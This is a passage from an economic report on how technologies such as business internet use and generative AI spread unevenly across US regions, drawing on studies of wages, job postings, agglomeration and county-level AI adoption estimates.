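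They also used instruments, as Doms and Lewis had for education. The first was the number of programmers that local firms employed in other counties, whose help should make internet projects easier without directly affecting local pay. The second was early local connections to ARPANET, the government-funded forerunner of the internet, and the third was the date when a state capped the prices that local telephone companies could charge new competitors. The fourth was each county's advanced internet use as predicted from its industries' use elsewhere. Most of the resulting estimates were close to the originals, though some were imprecise.

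These checks make it less likely that an earlier trend explains the result. They do less to rule out other causes that began around 1996 and favoured the same counties. The boom in technology shares and start-ups is an obvious candidate, since it raised demand for skilled workers in places that also adopted advanced uses of the internet early. The instrument based on local industries is especially vulnerable, because a county full of technology-heavy industries would have done well in the boom however its firms used the internet.

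Evidence on jobs is consistent with advanced internet use increasing the demand for workers. At average levels, such use was associated with 2.7 percentage points more employment growth in the leading counties than elsewhere. Among metropolitan counties, it was linked to wages only where unemployment had been relatively low in 1990, presumably because firms could hire without raising pay where more people were looking for work. It was also not linked to wages in the rust belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes.

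### Why so few counties gained

Forman and colleagues called their result a puzzle because they could not explain why wages responded only in places with so many advantages. When they tested each factor separately, high income, a large population and an educated workforce strengthened the link between internet use and wages, but a concentration of technology-heavy industries did not clearly do so. When they tested all four together, only population clearly strengthened the link, but the four occur together so often that the data cannot reliably separate their effects.

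One possible reason is that internet projects need skilled staff, so they raise average pay most where there are many skilled workers. Another is that firms with large existing computer systems could gain more from connecting them. Cities' larger labour markets, better communications and stronger competition may also have helped. In CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012), Greenstein calls each explanation plausible but says "none of them by themselves can explain the whole story."

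It is also unclear whether the higher pay went to skilled workers in general or only to programmers and other technical workers, whose gains alone could have been large enough to raise a county's average. Forman and colleagues could not tell which, because consistent county figures for programmers' pay before 1999 existed only for a few large cities. They also did not adjust for local living costs, so landlords may have captured part of the gain through higher rents.

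The leading counties kept their gains after the technology boom ended. Between 1999 and 2005, advanced use in 2000 was no longer associated with faster wage growth in these counties, but their earlier lead did not shrink. Harte-Hanks cut back its survey after the crash, so the survey cannot show when, or whether, smaller places caught up with the big cities in advanced use.

Later research on pay in technology jobs suggests a continuing divide. Greenstein (2021) found that wage inequality in these jobs had grown over several decades, both between places and within metropolitan areas. Agglomeration, particularly the pooling of skilled workers, had contributed to the differences between places since 2005.

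### Broadband and rural areas

Dial-up internet reached rural America quickly because it used existing telephone lines. Within a few years of the internet's opening to commerce, people could get a connection almost everywhere except in some of the poorest and most remote areas. Broadband, which is much faster, usually required companies to install new equipment or lines, and they did this first in cities, as power companies had done with electricity.

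Slow connections probably do not explain much of the big-city lead in the 2000 survey. Most medium-sized and large businesses could already get broadband, because providers tended to supply business districts before homes. Smaller firms and households in rural areas had fewer options, and the lack of infrastructure alone could hold them back.

In 2009, Congress set aside more than $7 billion to expand broadband, partly in the hope of raising incomes in poor and isolated regions. Forman and colleagues argue that subsidies for internet service in thinly populated areas would have little economic effect without considerable investment in skills and computing as well. But they studied larger businesses in the internet's first five years and measured success by wages. A connection could still help a small firm survive or a household use distant services without raising the county's average wage.

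Evidence on jobs is somewhat more encouraging. *Broadband and Local Growth* describes a 2007 study by Van Gaasbeck and colleagues, who followed Californian counties over time and found that when more households had broadband, counties had higher employment but fewer business sites. This does not show whether broadband or job growth came first, since a county gaining jobs also has more households able to pay for broadband.

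Counties with equally good internet connections may also gain very different amounts from them, depending on who lives there. Murray (2023), in *A Decomposition of the Relationship Between Internet Access and Earnings*, examined wages and incomes across the continental United States from 2010 to 2019 and allowed the effect of internet access to vary with local education. Murray notes that better access has raised companies' output and revenue, but the gains have been uneven across regions, industries and types of worker.

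## Jobs in new technologies and the places that pioneered them

The surveys of PCs and business internet use cover twelve years at most, so they cannot show how long a place keeps an early lead. Job advertisements allow a longer view because they mention technologies of many ages. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) used them to track hiring across the United States, and estimated that jobs in a new technology take about 50 years to spread evenly and that high-skill jobs stay longest in the places that pioneered it.

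### Finding the technologies and where they began

In the working-paper version, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024), Kalyani and colleagues started with about three million patents that American inventors applied for between 1976 and 2014. They listed the two-word phrases in these patents, dropped any already in use before 1970, and of the rest, kept only those from frequently cited patents.

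The remaining phrases included technologies such as "fingerprint sensor", but also problems such as "greenhouse gases" and management terms such as "performance metrics". To pick out the technologies, the researchers matched each phrase to a Wikipedia page and looked at the page's headings. Pages about technologies tend to have sections on uses or types, while pages about problems tend to have sections on causes or symptoms. Research assistants who sorted a sample by hand agreed with this filter only 73 percent of the time, but removing doubtful phrases hardly changed the results.

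A technology's emergence year is the first year in which it had at least 100 citation-weighted patents and that was followed by five years of growth of at least 10 percent a year. Kalyani and colleagues call 276 of the 1,286 technologies that emerged after 1976 "economically impactful" because they came up in more than 100 earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors. The researchers found 51 million online job postings from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the 1,286 technologies.

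To find where a technology began, they ranked urban areas by how many patents mentioned it in the ten years after it emerged. Starting from the top, they counted areas as pioneer locations until the total reached half of all those patents. The smartphone, which emerged in 2001, has five:

| Urban area | Share of early smartphone patents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 18% | 18% |
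| San Jose | 18% | 36% |
| Seattle | 6% | 42% |
| New York | 5% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 4% | 51% |

About 911,000 job postings mention smartphones, including postings for jobs designing, selling and repairing them. The postings cover the smartphone only from age nine to age 18, so they don't show its earliest jobs. Kalyani and colleagues filled in the missing years with technologies of other ages, such as the personal computer, which emerged in 1982, and augmented reality, which emerged in 2006. Similarly, a doctor could work out how children grow by measuring children of all ages for a few years, without following any one child from birth.

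### Two regions with most of the pioneers

Five urban areas (San Jose, San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Boston) produced 42 percent of the patents that mention an economically impactful technology. By comparison, the five areas with the most patents of any kind produced 32 percent of all patents, and the five with the most workers had 19 percent of the country's workers.

Silicon Valley accounts for 28.7 percent of the pioneer locations of these technologies, and the Northeast Corridor (Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington) accounts for another 27.6 percent. Kalyani and colleagues report the combined 56 percent as the share of technologies that came from these two regions, but strictly it is a share of pairs, each made up of a technology and one of its pioneer locations. The smartphone, for example, has five such pairs, three in the two regions and the others in Seattle and Los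 Angeles.

Some technologies had other centres. Detroit produced 33 percent of early patents on hybrid-electric vehicles, and Rochester, New York, the home of Kodak, produced 18 percent of those on digital imaging. The patent data cover only inventors living in the United States, so they leave out foreign smartphone pioneers such as Nokia in Finland.

### Where the 50 years comes from

For each technology and year, Kalyani and colleagues scored each urban area by dividing its share of the technology's job postings by its share of all job postings. They used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the scores varied across 917 urban areas. With four areas of equal size, the coefficient is 1.73 if one area has all the technology's postings, 0.71 if the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and zero if every area scores 1.

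By comparing each technology with itself at different ages, they estimated that

$$\text{coefficient of variation} = 8.27 - 0.153 \times \text{years since emergence}$$

This would reach zero after 54 years if the linear trend continued beyond the data. Each technology contributes at most ten years of job postings, and there is little data on technologies more than 30 years old. Comparing older technologies with younger ones, instead of with their own past, gives an estimate of 82 to 96 years.

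Complete evenness is also an extreme standard. College graduates are unevenly spread too, and Kalyani and colleagues calculate a coefficient of 2.90 for them. On the 54-year line, a technology's jobs would be as evenly spread as college graduates after about 35 years.

Part of the measured spread may come from having more postings to count. A technology with only 100 postings in a year must be missing from at least 817 of the 917 areas, and its coefficient will tend to fall as its postings increase. Kalyani and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out technologies with fewer than 1,000 postings and giving more weight to common ones. They could not fully separate a technology's ageing from other changes during the 2010s, because every technology gets a year older each calendar year. Employers also stop mentioning technologies that everybody uses, such as electric light.

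The answer also depends on the date chosen as a technology's start. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the research, followed 29 technologies from the time when executives and investors began to discuss them widely. It dated the self-driving car to 2014, whereas the later version, which used patents, dated it to 2007. The general pattern was still the same, with jobs becoming more evenly spread in 28 of the 29 technologies.

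So "several decades" is a safer summary than 50 years. The estimate is for the spread of jobs, and use of a technology such as AI may spread at a different pace.

### The jobs that stayed behind

Kalyani and colleagues next measured how far pioneer locations led other areas in job postings for the technologies they had pioneered. An area with its proportionate share of these postings scores 1, and a lead of 1 in the table means that the pioneer's score is one point higher than it would otherwise be. High-skill jobs are in occupations where more than 60 percent of workers have a college degree, and low-skill jobs are in those where fewer than 30 percent do.

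| Type of job | Lead at emergence | Fall in lead per year | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill | 1.32 | 0.029 | 45 |
| Low-skill | 1.13 | 0.036 | 31 |
| Using the technology | 1.58 | 0.030 | 52 |
| Researching, developing or producing it | 1.97 | 0.021, not significant | No clear end |

These durations are also extrapolations. For all jobs in economically impactful technologies, the average lead was about 0.8 when the technologies were as old as the smartphone was in 2010, and 0.5 when they were as old as it was in 2019.

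Jobs using a technology spread across the country much faster than jobs developing or producing it. The coefficient of variation fell by 3.6 percent a year for jobs using the technology and by 1.4 percent for jobs developing or producing it. The true difference may be larger, because the program that sorted the postings put only about two thirds of them in the right group, and such errors would make the two groups look more alike. The difference between the two types of job in the pioneers' lead could be due to chance.

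Skill requirements for jobs in new technologies fell slowly. When an economically impactful technology emerged, about 57 percent of its jobs required a college degree, judging by the education of people in the same occupations. After 30 years the figure was still 50 percent. By comparison, 30 percent of Americans had a degree in 2015. The shift from developing technologies to using them accounts for about a fifth of the decline. Kalyani and colleagues found no sign that on-the-job training had replaced formal education.

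The estimates adjust for places like San Francisco having many jobs in all kinds of new technology, so the lead in the table is specific to the technologies a place pioneered. That lead could still reflect an older local industry that attracted both the inventors and the later jobs, as Detroit's car industry plausibly did with hybrid vehicles.

### Why firms gather in one place

The economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic explanation of industrial clusters in 1890. Many firms in one place can support specialised suppliers that no single firm could keep busy. A modern example is contract programmers, who probably made advanced internet projects cheaper in big cities. A large cluster also makes it easier to match workers to jobs, since an engineer whose employer fails can find similar work without moving, and a firm can find someone with a rare skill. People also learn from others who work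 on similar problems, by talking to them or hiring them.

The best-known direct test of whether a cluster makes its members more productive is *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters held 69 percent of inventors in computer science, 77 percent in semiconductors and 59 percent in biology. Moretti reported that inventors who moved to a city with more inventors in their field produced more and better patents. The main estimate implies that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5 percent.

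That result no longer looks secure. In a 2026 comment under the same title, Michael Wiebe found two serious errors. Moretti had checked whether inventors' output rose after they moved to larger clusters, since a rise that began before the move would suggest that promising inventors prefer big clusters. But his calculation did not use the change in cluster size that the move caused. When Wiebe corrected this, he found no clear effect of moving on patenting. Cluster size might not matter, or the data might record many moves wrongly.

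The second error affected Moretti's instrument, which used growth in the number of inventors in other cities to predict the size of a local cluster. The program should have subtracted last year's number from this year's in the same city, but because the data were in the wrong order, it sometimes subtracted one city's number from another's. With the correct subtraction, the estimated effect was no longer significant.

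A doubling of cluster size is still associated with about 4 percent more patents. But Wiebe's appendix shows that it is also associated with about 5 percent fewer citations per patent, whereas Moretti had reported more citations. Firms in big clusters may file more weak patents to use in lawsuits. In the post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises readers not to change their minds much about agglomeration because of Moretti's study.

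*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses instruments involving state taxes and reports that arrivals of top inventors have a causal effect on local inventors' patenting. For now, though, the persistence of pioneer locations is better established than the reasons for it.

### How a small lead can lock in

If firms do gain from being near each other, an early lead can last even when nothing else favours the leading place. A simple model shows how. Two equal regions, North and South, compete for new firms, and each firm chooses the region where its yearly profit would be higher:

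$$\pi_i = v + (g-k)\,n_i$$

Here n<sub>i</sub> is the number of firms already in region i, and v is what a firm would earn with no others nearby. Each existing firm adds g to a newcomer's profit through suppliers, workers and ideas, but costs it k by pushing up rents and wages. North is therefore more profitable than South by

$$\pi_N-\pi_S=(g-k)(n_N-n_S)$$

Let g be $3,000 and k be $2,000, and let both regions start with ten firms. The next founder has no financial reason to prefer either region and picks North because of family there.

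| Firms in North | Firms in South | Extra yearly profit in North for the next firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $0 |
| 11 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | $90,000 |

North's one extra firm leads the next newcomer to choose North too, and every later newcomer has a stronger reason to do the same. South could have attracted the second newcomer with a subsidy of just over $1,000 a year. Once North has 100 firms, South would have to offer the next newcomer more than $90,000 a year.

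High rents and wages end North's lead only if each additional firm raises them so much that k exceeds g. A new technology can also end the lead by making the old cluster's suppliers and skills less useful. The table shows what the next firm would do in each case when North has 100 firms and South has 10.

| | Gain per existing firm | Cost per existing firm | Advantage of North |
|---|---|---|---|
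| Original technology | $3,000 | $2,000 | $90,000 |
| Steeper rents and wages | $3,000 | $3,500 | −$45,000 |
| New technology, half the old gains carry over | $1,500 | $2,000 | −$45,000 |
| Sales and repair work | $500 | $2,000 | −$135,000 |

With steeper costs, new firms choose South only until the two regions are the same size, but a new technology can reverse the lead. The first firms to use it start in South, where rents are low. If they gain the full $3,000 from each other, every arrival makes South more attractive to the next. In this example, the reversal happens if less than two thirds of the old gains carry over. In 1993 the economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon made a similar argument about countries. The leading country earns high wages with the old technology and has little reason to switch to a new one that is no better at first, so a country with lower wages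 may adopt it and eventually overtake the leader.

The last row of the table fits what Kalyani and colleagues found. Work that gains little from being in a cluster moves to cheaper places, while research stays. Sales and repair jobs also spread for the simpler reason that customers live everywhere.

Industries are more concentrated in the model than in reality because its firms are all alike and so make the same choice. Real firms differ in how much they need neighbours or cheap land, and few industries end up entirely in one place. The model's regions are also equal, whereas real pioneer locations tend to have more research universities and better-educated workers, and those advantages could keep a place ahead without any lock-in.

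### Places that lost their lead

Rochester is the clearest case of a new technology shrinking an established cluster. Kodak built an early digital camera in 1975, and Rochester produced more early digital imaging patents than any other American urban area. But Kodak made its money from film, and its workforce collapsed as digital photography spread. In a 2019 working paper, Moretti found that Rochester's cluster of inventors shrank by 49 percent after 1996. By 2007, the output of inventors outside Kodak had fallen by 21 percent relative to that of inventors in other cities.

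The model predicts this when neighbours disappear. None of the ten problems Wiebe lists is specifically about Rochester, though one concerns how Moretti prepared the patent data. A single city is also weak evidence, because something else may have gone wrong there at the same time. For example, Xerox, another large Rochester employer, was in financial trouble around 2000.

Boston lost its lead in minicomputers but remained a centre of invention. In the 1970s, companies along Route 128, the highway around the city, dominated the market for these computers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Workstations and personal computers displaced minicomputers in the 1980s, and Silicon Valley pulled ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that Route 128 companies had kept their knowledge and staff to themselves, while Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often and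 shared what they knew. Boston still had its universities, however, and it is still among the five leading areas for patents on economically impactful technologies.

A region's lead can shrink even if its leading companies don't fail, as Detroit's car makers show. Bloom and colleagues compared where Ford and General Motors advertised jobs before and after 2014, when self-driving cars became a major business topic. Both companies shifted postings from Detroit to other places that had pioneered self-driving technology, especially Silicon Valley. In those places, 22 percent of Ford's postings and 65 percent of General Motors' involved self-driving cars, compared with less than 5 percent elsewhere. Pioneer locations may keep their lead partly because established companies from other regions bring jobs to them. But the comparison covers only two companies and does not show whether the shift reduced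 Detroit's total employment.

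## Where generative AI is used in the United States

Job advertisements show where employers want people who can work with a technology. Many more people use generative AI (models that produce text, computer code or images on request) at home or in jobs whose advertisements never mention it. Researchers have mapped this use from web searches, data from personal computers, conversations with Claude and a government survey of firms. The maps mostly show rural southern and Appalachian states trailing, but they differ on which places lead.

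### Searches for ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Daepp and Counts of Microsoft traced billions of Bing searches from the next six months to American counties. In the median county, 6.2 of every 10,000 searches mentioned ChatGPT.

Rates were highest in Washington and California. They were lowest in three Gulf states (Louisiana, Alabama and Mississippi), three Appalachian ones (West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee), New Mexico and South Dakota.

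Daepp and Counts also used the Getis-Ord statistic to look for clusters of counties with high or low interest in ChatGPT. They found hot spots around the big West Coast cities, Salt Lake City, Denver, Minneapolis, Atlanta and three Texas cities, and along much of the coast from Boston to Washington, D.C. Most cold spots were rural, in places such as northern Michigan and West Virginia, but some were around Memphis, Baton Rouge and Jackson, so being near a city did not guarantee high interest.

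Education showed a steep gradient. In the tenth of counties with the most college graduates, the median rate was 7.7 searches per 10,000, compared with 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest. To separate education from income, industry and other features, Daepp and Counts fitted a model to 2,397 counties:

$$\ln E(\text{ChatGPT searches}_i)=\ln(\text{all searches}_i)+\beta X_i+u_{\text{state}(i)}$$

X stands for the features of county i, and u raises or lowers the search rate across a whole state, so the results mostly compare counties within the same state. The table gives e<sup>β</sup>, the factor by which the search rate changes when a county has one standard deviation more of a feature and is otherwise the same. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

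| Feature of the county | Education left out | Education included |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | – | 1.43* |
| Median income | 1.05* | 0.96* |
| Rural residents | 0.93* | 1.00 |
| Asian residents | 1.16* | 1.08* |
| Hispanic residents | 0.98* | 1.04* |
| Technology jobs | 1.03 | 0.92* |

A county with one standard deviation more graduates would have about 8.9 searches per 10,000 instead of 6.2. Once the model includes education, rural counties no longer have lower rates than similar urban ones. Forman and colleagues similarly found that the big-city lead in email and web browsing disappeared when they compared similar business sites.

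Counties with many technology jobs also have many graduates, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the result for technology jobs does not mean that programmers ignored ChatGPT. When Daepp and Counts repeated the analysis with Google data for 198 metropolitan areas, technology jobs had no significant effect, while the figure for education was still 1.33.

Searches are only a proxy for use. Daepp and Counts argue that search data understate the gaps in use, because they miss both people without internet access and regular users who no longer need to search. But the data could overstate the gaps if people in educated counties were more likely to search out of curiosity for a tool they saw in the news and never use it. The smallest places are also missing, because Daepp and Counts excluded figures based on fewer than 50 people to protect privacy.

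### Microsoft's county estimates

*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used AI tools in each American county. These researchers also work at Microsoft, but their data record actual use of AI services, including competitors'.

| Type of county | Share of working-age people using AI |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 32.9% |
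| Outside metropolitan areas, with an urban population of 5,000 to 49,999 | 21.8% |
| Rural, with an urban population below 5,000 | 16.2% |

The national average was about 31 percent. Microsoft's national figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Washington, D.C., had the highest rate of generative AI use, at almost 40 percent, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also ranked high, while many older industrial areas ranked low.

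College towns had the highest AI adoption rates. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, led with 73.2 percent according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), or 73.7 percent according to Fortune (2026). Harrisonburg, Virginia, and Madison County, Idaho, followed with about 67 percent each. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, the top 15 all had a college or university.

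These figures are not simple counts. Misra and colleagues produced them in five steps:

1. They measured the share of regular Microsoft users in each county who used a service such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. A regular user spent at least 90 minutes a month on a device, usually a desktop or laptop computer. Internet addresses gave rough locations.
2. They combined each county's own data with what a statistical model predicted for it.
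3. For 268 of the 3,143 counties, where the results looked unreliable, they used a simpler estimate based on the state and residents' ages.
4. They adjusted for local access to computers, smartphones and broadband.
5. They scaled all the estimates to match Microsoft's national figure.

The model in the second step is

$$\ln\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}=\alpha+\beta x_i+s_{\text{state}(i)}+u_i+\varepsilon_i$$

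Here μ is the county's underlying rate of AI use and α is a national baseline. The features x are residents' ages and whether the county is metropolitan, smaller urban or rural. The term s covers anything shared by a whole state, u moves each county's estimate closer to those of its neighbours, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

The model's prediction counts for less in counties with more data. As a simplified example, suppose the prediction for a county is 20 percent and carries as much weight as 200 local users. If 40 percent of the county's own users have AI tools, the final estimate is 21.8 percent for a county with 20 users and 39.8 percent for a county with 20,000. Estimates for big cities therefore rest almost entirely on local data. The estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, is based nearly all on its neighbouring counties, its age mix and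 its rural status.

### Why the county map cannot show clustering

Because the model assumes that neighbouring counties are alike, it can create clusters that were not in the original data. For example, six counties in a row, three at 40 percent and three at 10, can be ordered so that Moran's I is −0.2, the average expected by chance. Replacing each county's rate with the average of its own rate and its neighbours' mean rate then makes Moran's I positive, which indicates clustering.

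| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Smoothed rate | 40 | 32.5 | 25 | 25 | 17.5 | 10 | 0.48 |

The smoothed map shows use falling steadily along the row, although the true rates have no such pattern. Microsoft's model smooths much less than this where it has plenty of data, but a Moran's I calculated from its estimates would still partly reflect the model's assumption that neighboring places have similar rates.

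A test by Misra and colleagues provides better evidence. In each of the five largest states, they hid the data for a block of adjoining counties, about a fifth of the state, and predicted the hidden figures with and without the neighbour term. The term reduced errors by 10 to 18 percent in California, Florida and Pennsylvania. In Texas and New York, predictions were as good or slightly better without it. In some states, then, neighbouring counties seem to resemble each other more than their residents' ages and their degree of urbanisation would predict. But the test did not account for education, which also tends to be similar in neighbouring counties.

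Misra and colleagues also left out one state at a time and predicted AI use in its larger counties from age and county type alone. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates and differed from them by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The two sets of figures agree partly because both use the same adjustments for computers and broadband. Nobody has an independent count of AI users by county to check either set against.

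The urban-rural gap also depends partly on these adjustments. They lower the estimates for counties with little broadband, which is reasonable, but it means researchers cannot use the estimates to measure how much broadband affects AI use.

### Claude and computer workers

In November 2025, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation between states in Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person. Washington, D.C., Virginia and Washington State were among the places where that share was high. Income was a less clear predictor of use.

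The link fits what people do with Claude, since about a third of conversations in its consumer version involved computing tasks, such as fixing software errors. More generally, use was higher in states whose mix of occupations resembled the mix of tasks in Claude conversations. It tended to be higher in states with many arts and media workers and lower in those with many transport workers.

It would be easy to conclude that two thirds of the gap is a composition effect, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose computer workers are 4 percent of the national workforce and have all the computing conversations, while everyone has the other kinds at the same rate. If t is the percentage of a state's workers in computing, its use relative to the national average would be

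$$0.66+0.34\times\frac{t}{4}$$

| Computer workers in the state | Predicted Claude use (national average = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 |
| 2% | 0.83 |
| 4% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.51 |

The real gaps were far larger. According to Brookings, a research institute, Anthropic's September 2025 figures ranged from 0.21 in Mississippi to 3.82 in Washington, D.C. On the assumptions above, D.C. would need 37 percent of its workers in computing to reach 3.82, and even a state with no computer workers would score three times as high as Mississippi. The number of computer workers must therefore be correlated with other differences that affect use, such as education or the amount of office work. Programmers may also encourage the people around them to use Claude.

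(Anthropic writes that each 1 percent increase in the share of computer workers goes with 0.36 percent more use. That would require D.C. to have about 3,000 times Mississippi's share. An increase of 0.36 in the index for each percentage point would fit the gaps much better.)

### Use by firms

Firms used AI unevenly well before ChatGPT. In a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms, Kristina McElheran and co-authors found that fewer than 6 percent used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. Among start-ups, AI use was highest in a handful of large cities and emerging hubs.

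The Census Bureau now asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In early 2026, 18.2 percent of American firms used AI, according to figures published by Voronoi (2026), a data-graphics site. Colorado led with 23.2 percent, followed by Arizona with 22.9 and Washington, D.C., with 22.5. West Virginia came last with 10.8 percent. In *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*, O'Bannon (2026) reports the same three leaders for the first half of 2026.

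The order of those three means little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms answered a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, an average of about 2,300 per state. With 2,300 answers, a figure near 20 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the margin is wider in small places such as D.C. The gap between Colorado and West Virginia is much too large to be chance. But only about one firm in ten responded, so the results could be misleading if firms that use AI were more willing to answer in some states than in others.

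Some large states with many technology or finance companies were only slightly ahead of the country as a whole, or were behind it. The North Carolina Department of Commerce put the share of firms using AI at 20 percent in Texas, 19 percent in California and North Carolina, and only 14 percent in New York. New York's figure is less surprising because the survey counts each firm once, so a corner shop affects the result as much as a bank does. Nationally, 18 percent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put the share at 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

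The Bureau also publishes figures for the 25 largest metropolitan areas. San Jose, Austin and Boston had the highest shares of firms that expected to use AI within six months, according to the University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026).

Older state figures from this survey cannot be compared in level with newer ones, because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. In early 2024, 5.4 percent of firms nationally used AI, and Colorado and D.C. were already ahead at 7.4 and 7.2 percent (Schneider, 2024, *Companies using AI have nearly doubled—but only to 5.4%, Census Bureau finds*). At that time the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The new question covers any business function, including marketing and office work, and the national figure was about twice as high under it (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily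 but unevenly*).

### Why the state rankings differ

| Source | What it measures | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daepp and Counts, 2022–23 | Share of Bing searches mentioning ChatGPT | Washington, California | Mississippi, West Virginia |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude use per working-age person | Washington, D.C. | Mississippi |
| Misra and colleagues, 2026 | Share of working-age people using any AI tool | Maryland, Utah, Texas | West Virginia, Maine |
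| Census Bureau, 2026 | Share of firms using AI | Colorado, Arizona | West Virginia |

Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft estimates how many people use any AI tool. This difference helps explain why Claude use varies much more between states than Microsoft's estimates do. In those estimates, Maryland's rate of 36.3 percent was only about 1.2 times the national average. Suppose 36 of every 100 people in one state use AI and have ten conversations each, while 30 of every 100 in another use it and have four each. The first state has 1.2 times as many users per 100 people but three times as many conversations.

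Each company's data also reflect its particular customers. Claude is especially popular for programming, so states with many programmers tend to show higher use in its data. Microsoft's data come mainly from its own users on desktop and laptop computers, so it has to estimate AI use on phones, and its estimates may be more accurate for some states than others.

Commuting probably raises D.C.'s Claude score. Many people who work in D.C. live in Maryland or Virginia, so their conversations at work count towards D.C.'s usage but they count towards their home state's population. Microsoft's measure starts with the share of local computer users who use AI, so commuters count in both the numerator and the denominator.

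Microsoft's top five states were within two percentage points of each other, so small errors could easily change their order.

How widely Minnesota appears to use AI depends on the measure. Minneapolis was a hot spot for ChatGPT searches, and Garcia Luna reports that 20 percent of the state's firms used AI, about the national rate. But Axios (2026) reports that Minnesota ranked 38th in Microsoft's estimates. Even in its metropolitan counties, 28.4 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties nationally.

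### Weighing the explanations

Industry mix affects how many of a state's firms use AI, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between states. Garcia Luna reports that nearly 40 percent of firms in information and professional services used AI, compared with about 12 percent in manufacturing and less than 10 percent in construction. Suppose the rate is 40 percent in information and professional services and 13 percent in all other industries. A state with a quarter of its firms in the first group would have a rate of 19.8 percent, and a state with a tenth would have 15.7 percent. That difference of about 4 points is a third of the gap between Colorado and West Virginia.

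Misra and colleagues also found higher AI use in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, after accounting for age, income and county type. Counties with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining had lower use. These are county-level correlations, so they do not show whether the people in those jobs are the ones using AI.

Education and age are harder to separate. Daepp and Counts found that education was the strongest predictor of searches, but their model did not include age. Misra and colleagues found a strong link with the share of people aged 18 to 24, but neither their main model nor their industry analysis included education. Each result may therefore include some of the effect of the missing factor, especially in college towns, which have many students and highly educated staff.

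Education and age probably both matter. Daepp and Counts cite a March 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which adults with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely to have heard of ChatGPT as adults with no more than a high school education. Misra and colleagues cite surveys showing that younger adults use AI more. These surveys asked individuals, so the patterns don't just come from comparing county averages.

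Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports average use of 28.6 percent in counties with a high share of people aged 18 to 24, compared with 20.3 percent in others. The simplest explanation is a composition effect, in which young people use AI more wherever they live. Williamsburg's rate of 73.2 percent seems too high for that to be the only reason. About 36 percent of its residents are aged 18 to 24, so they might make up half of its working-age population. Even if they all used AI, 46 percent of the other working-age residents would also have to use it for the city to reach that rate, and 46 percent is well above the national average.

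Williamsburg's other residents may use AI more because many work at the college or because they learn from students, or Microsoft's method may overestimate use in towns with many laptops. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, told Route Fifty that his team planned to check how far use falls in college towns when students leave for the summer. If the remaining residents used AI at an ordinary rate, students would explain most of Williamsburg's lead.

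Attitudes toward AI may add to the urban-rural gap. Axios reports that more than half of urban residents thought AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40 percent of rural residents. But using AI may lead people to trust it more, so distrust could be a result of low use as well as a cause.

The evidence that generative AI spreads through contact between neighbouring places is weak. In Daepp and Counts's study, Moran's I, which measures how alike neighbouring counties are, fell from 0.26 to 0.18 after accounting for education and the other features, so neighbouring counties remained more alike than those features would predict. People learning from others nearby could explain this, but so could age, which the model left out, or errors in location. If some of one county's users are counted in the county next door, the two will look more alike than they are.

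On the search map, ChatGPT also does not appear to have spread outward from San Francisco, where it was developed. Within six months of its release, search rates were high in places thousands of kilometres apart, and states that began with low rates stayed near the bottom. News of ChatGPT reached the whole country almost at once, so differences in who lived in each place probably mattered more at first than distance from the earliest users. Friends and colleagues could still have influenced whether people who had heard of it went on to use it, but none of these maps shows who knows whom.

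## Whether gaps in AI use are closing

Finding out whether lagging places are catching up requires measurements from more than one date. Anthropic measured Claude use in US states three times between August 2025 and February 2026. After the second measurement, it estimated that use per person could become equal across the country in 2 to 5 years. After the third, it raised the estimate to 5 to 9 years. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has found that the gap between countries is closing.

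### A model of convergence

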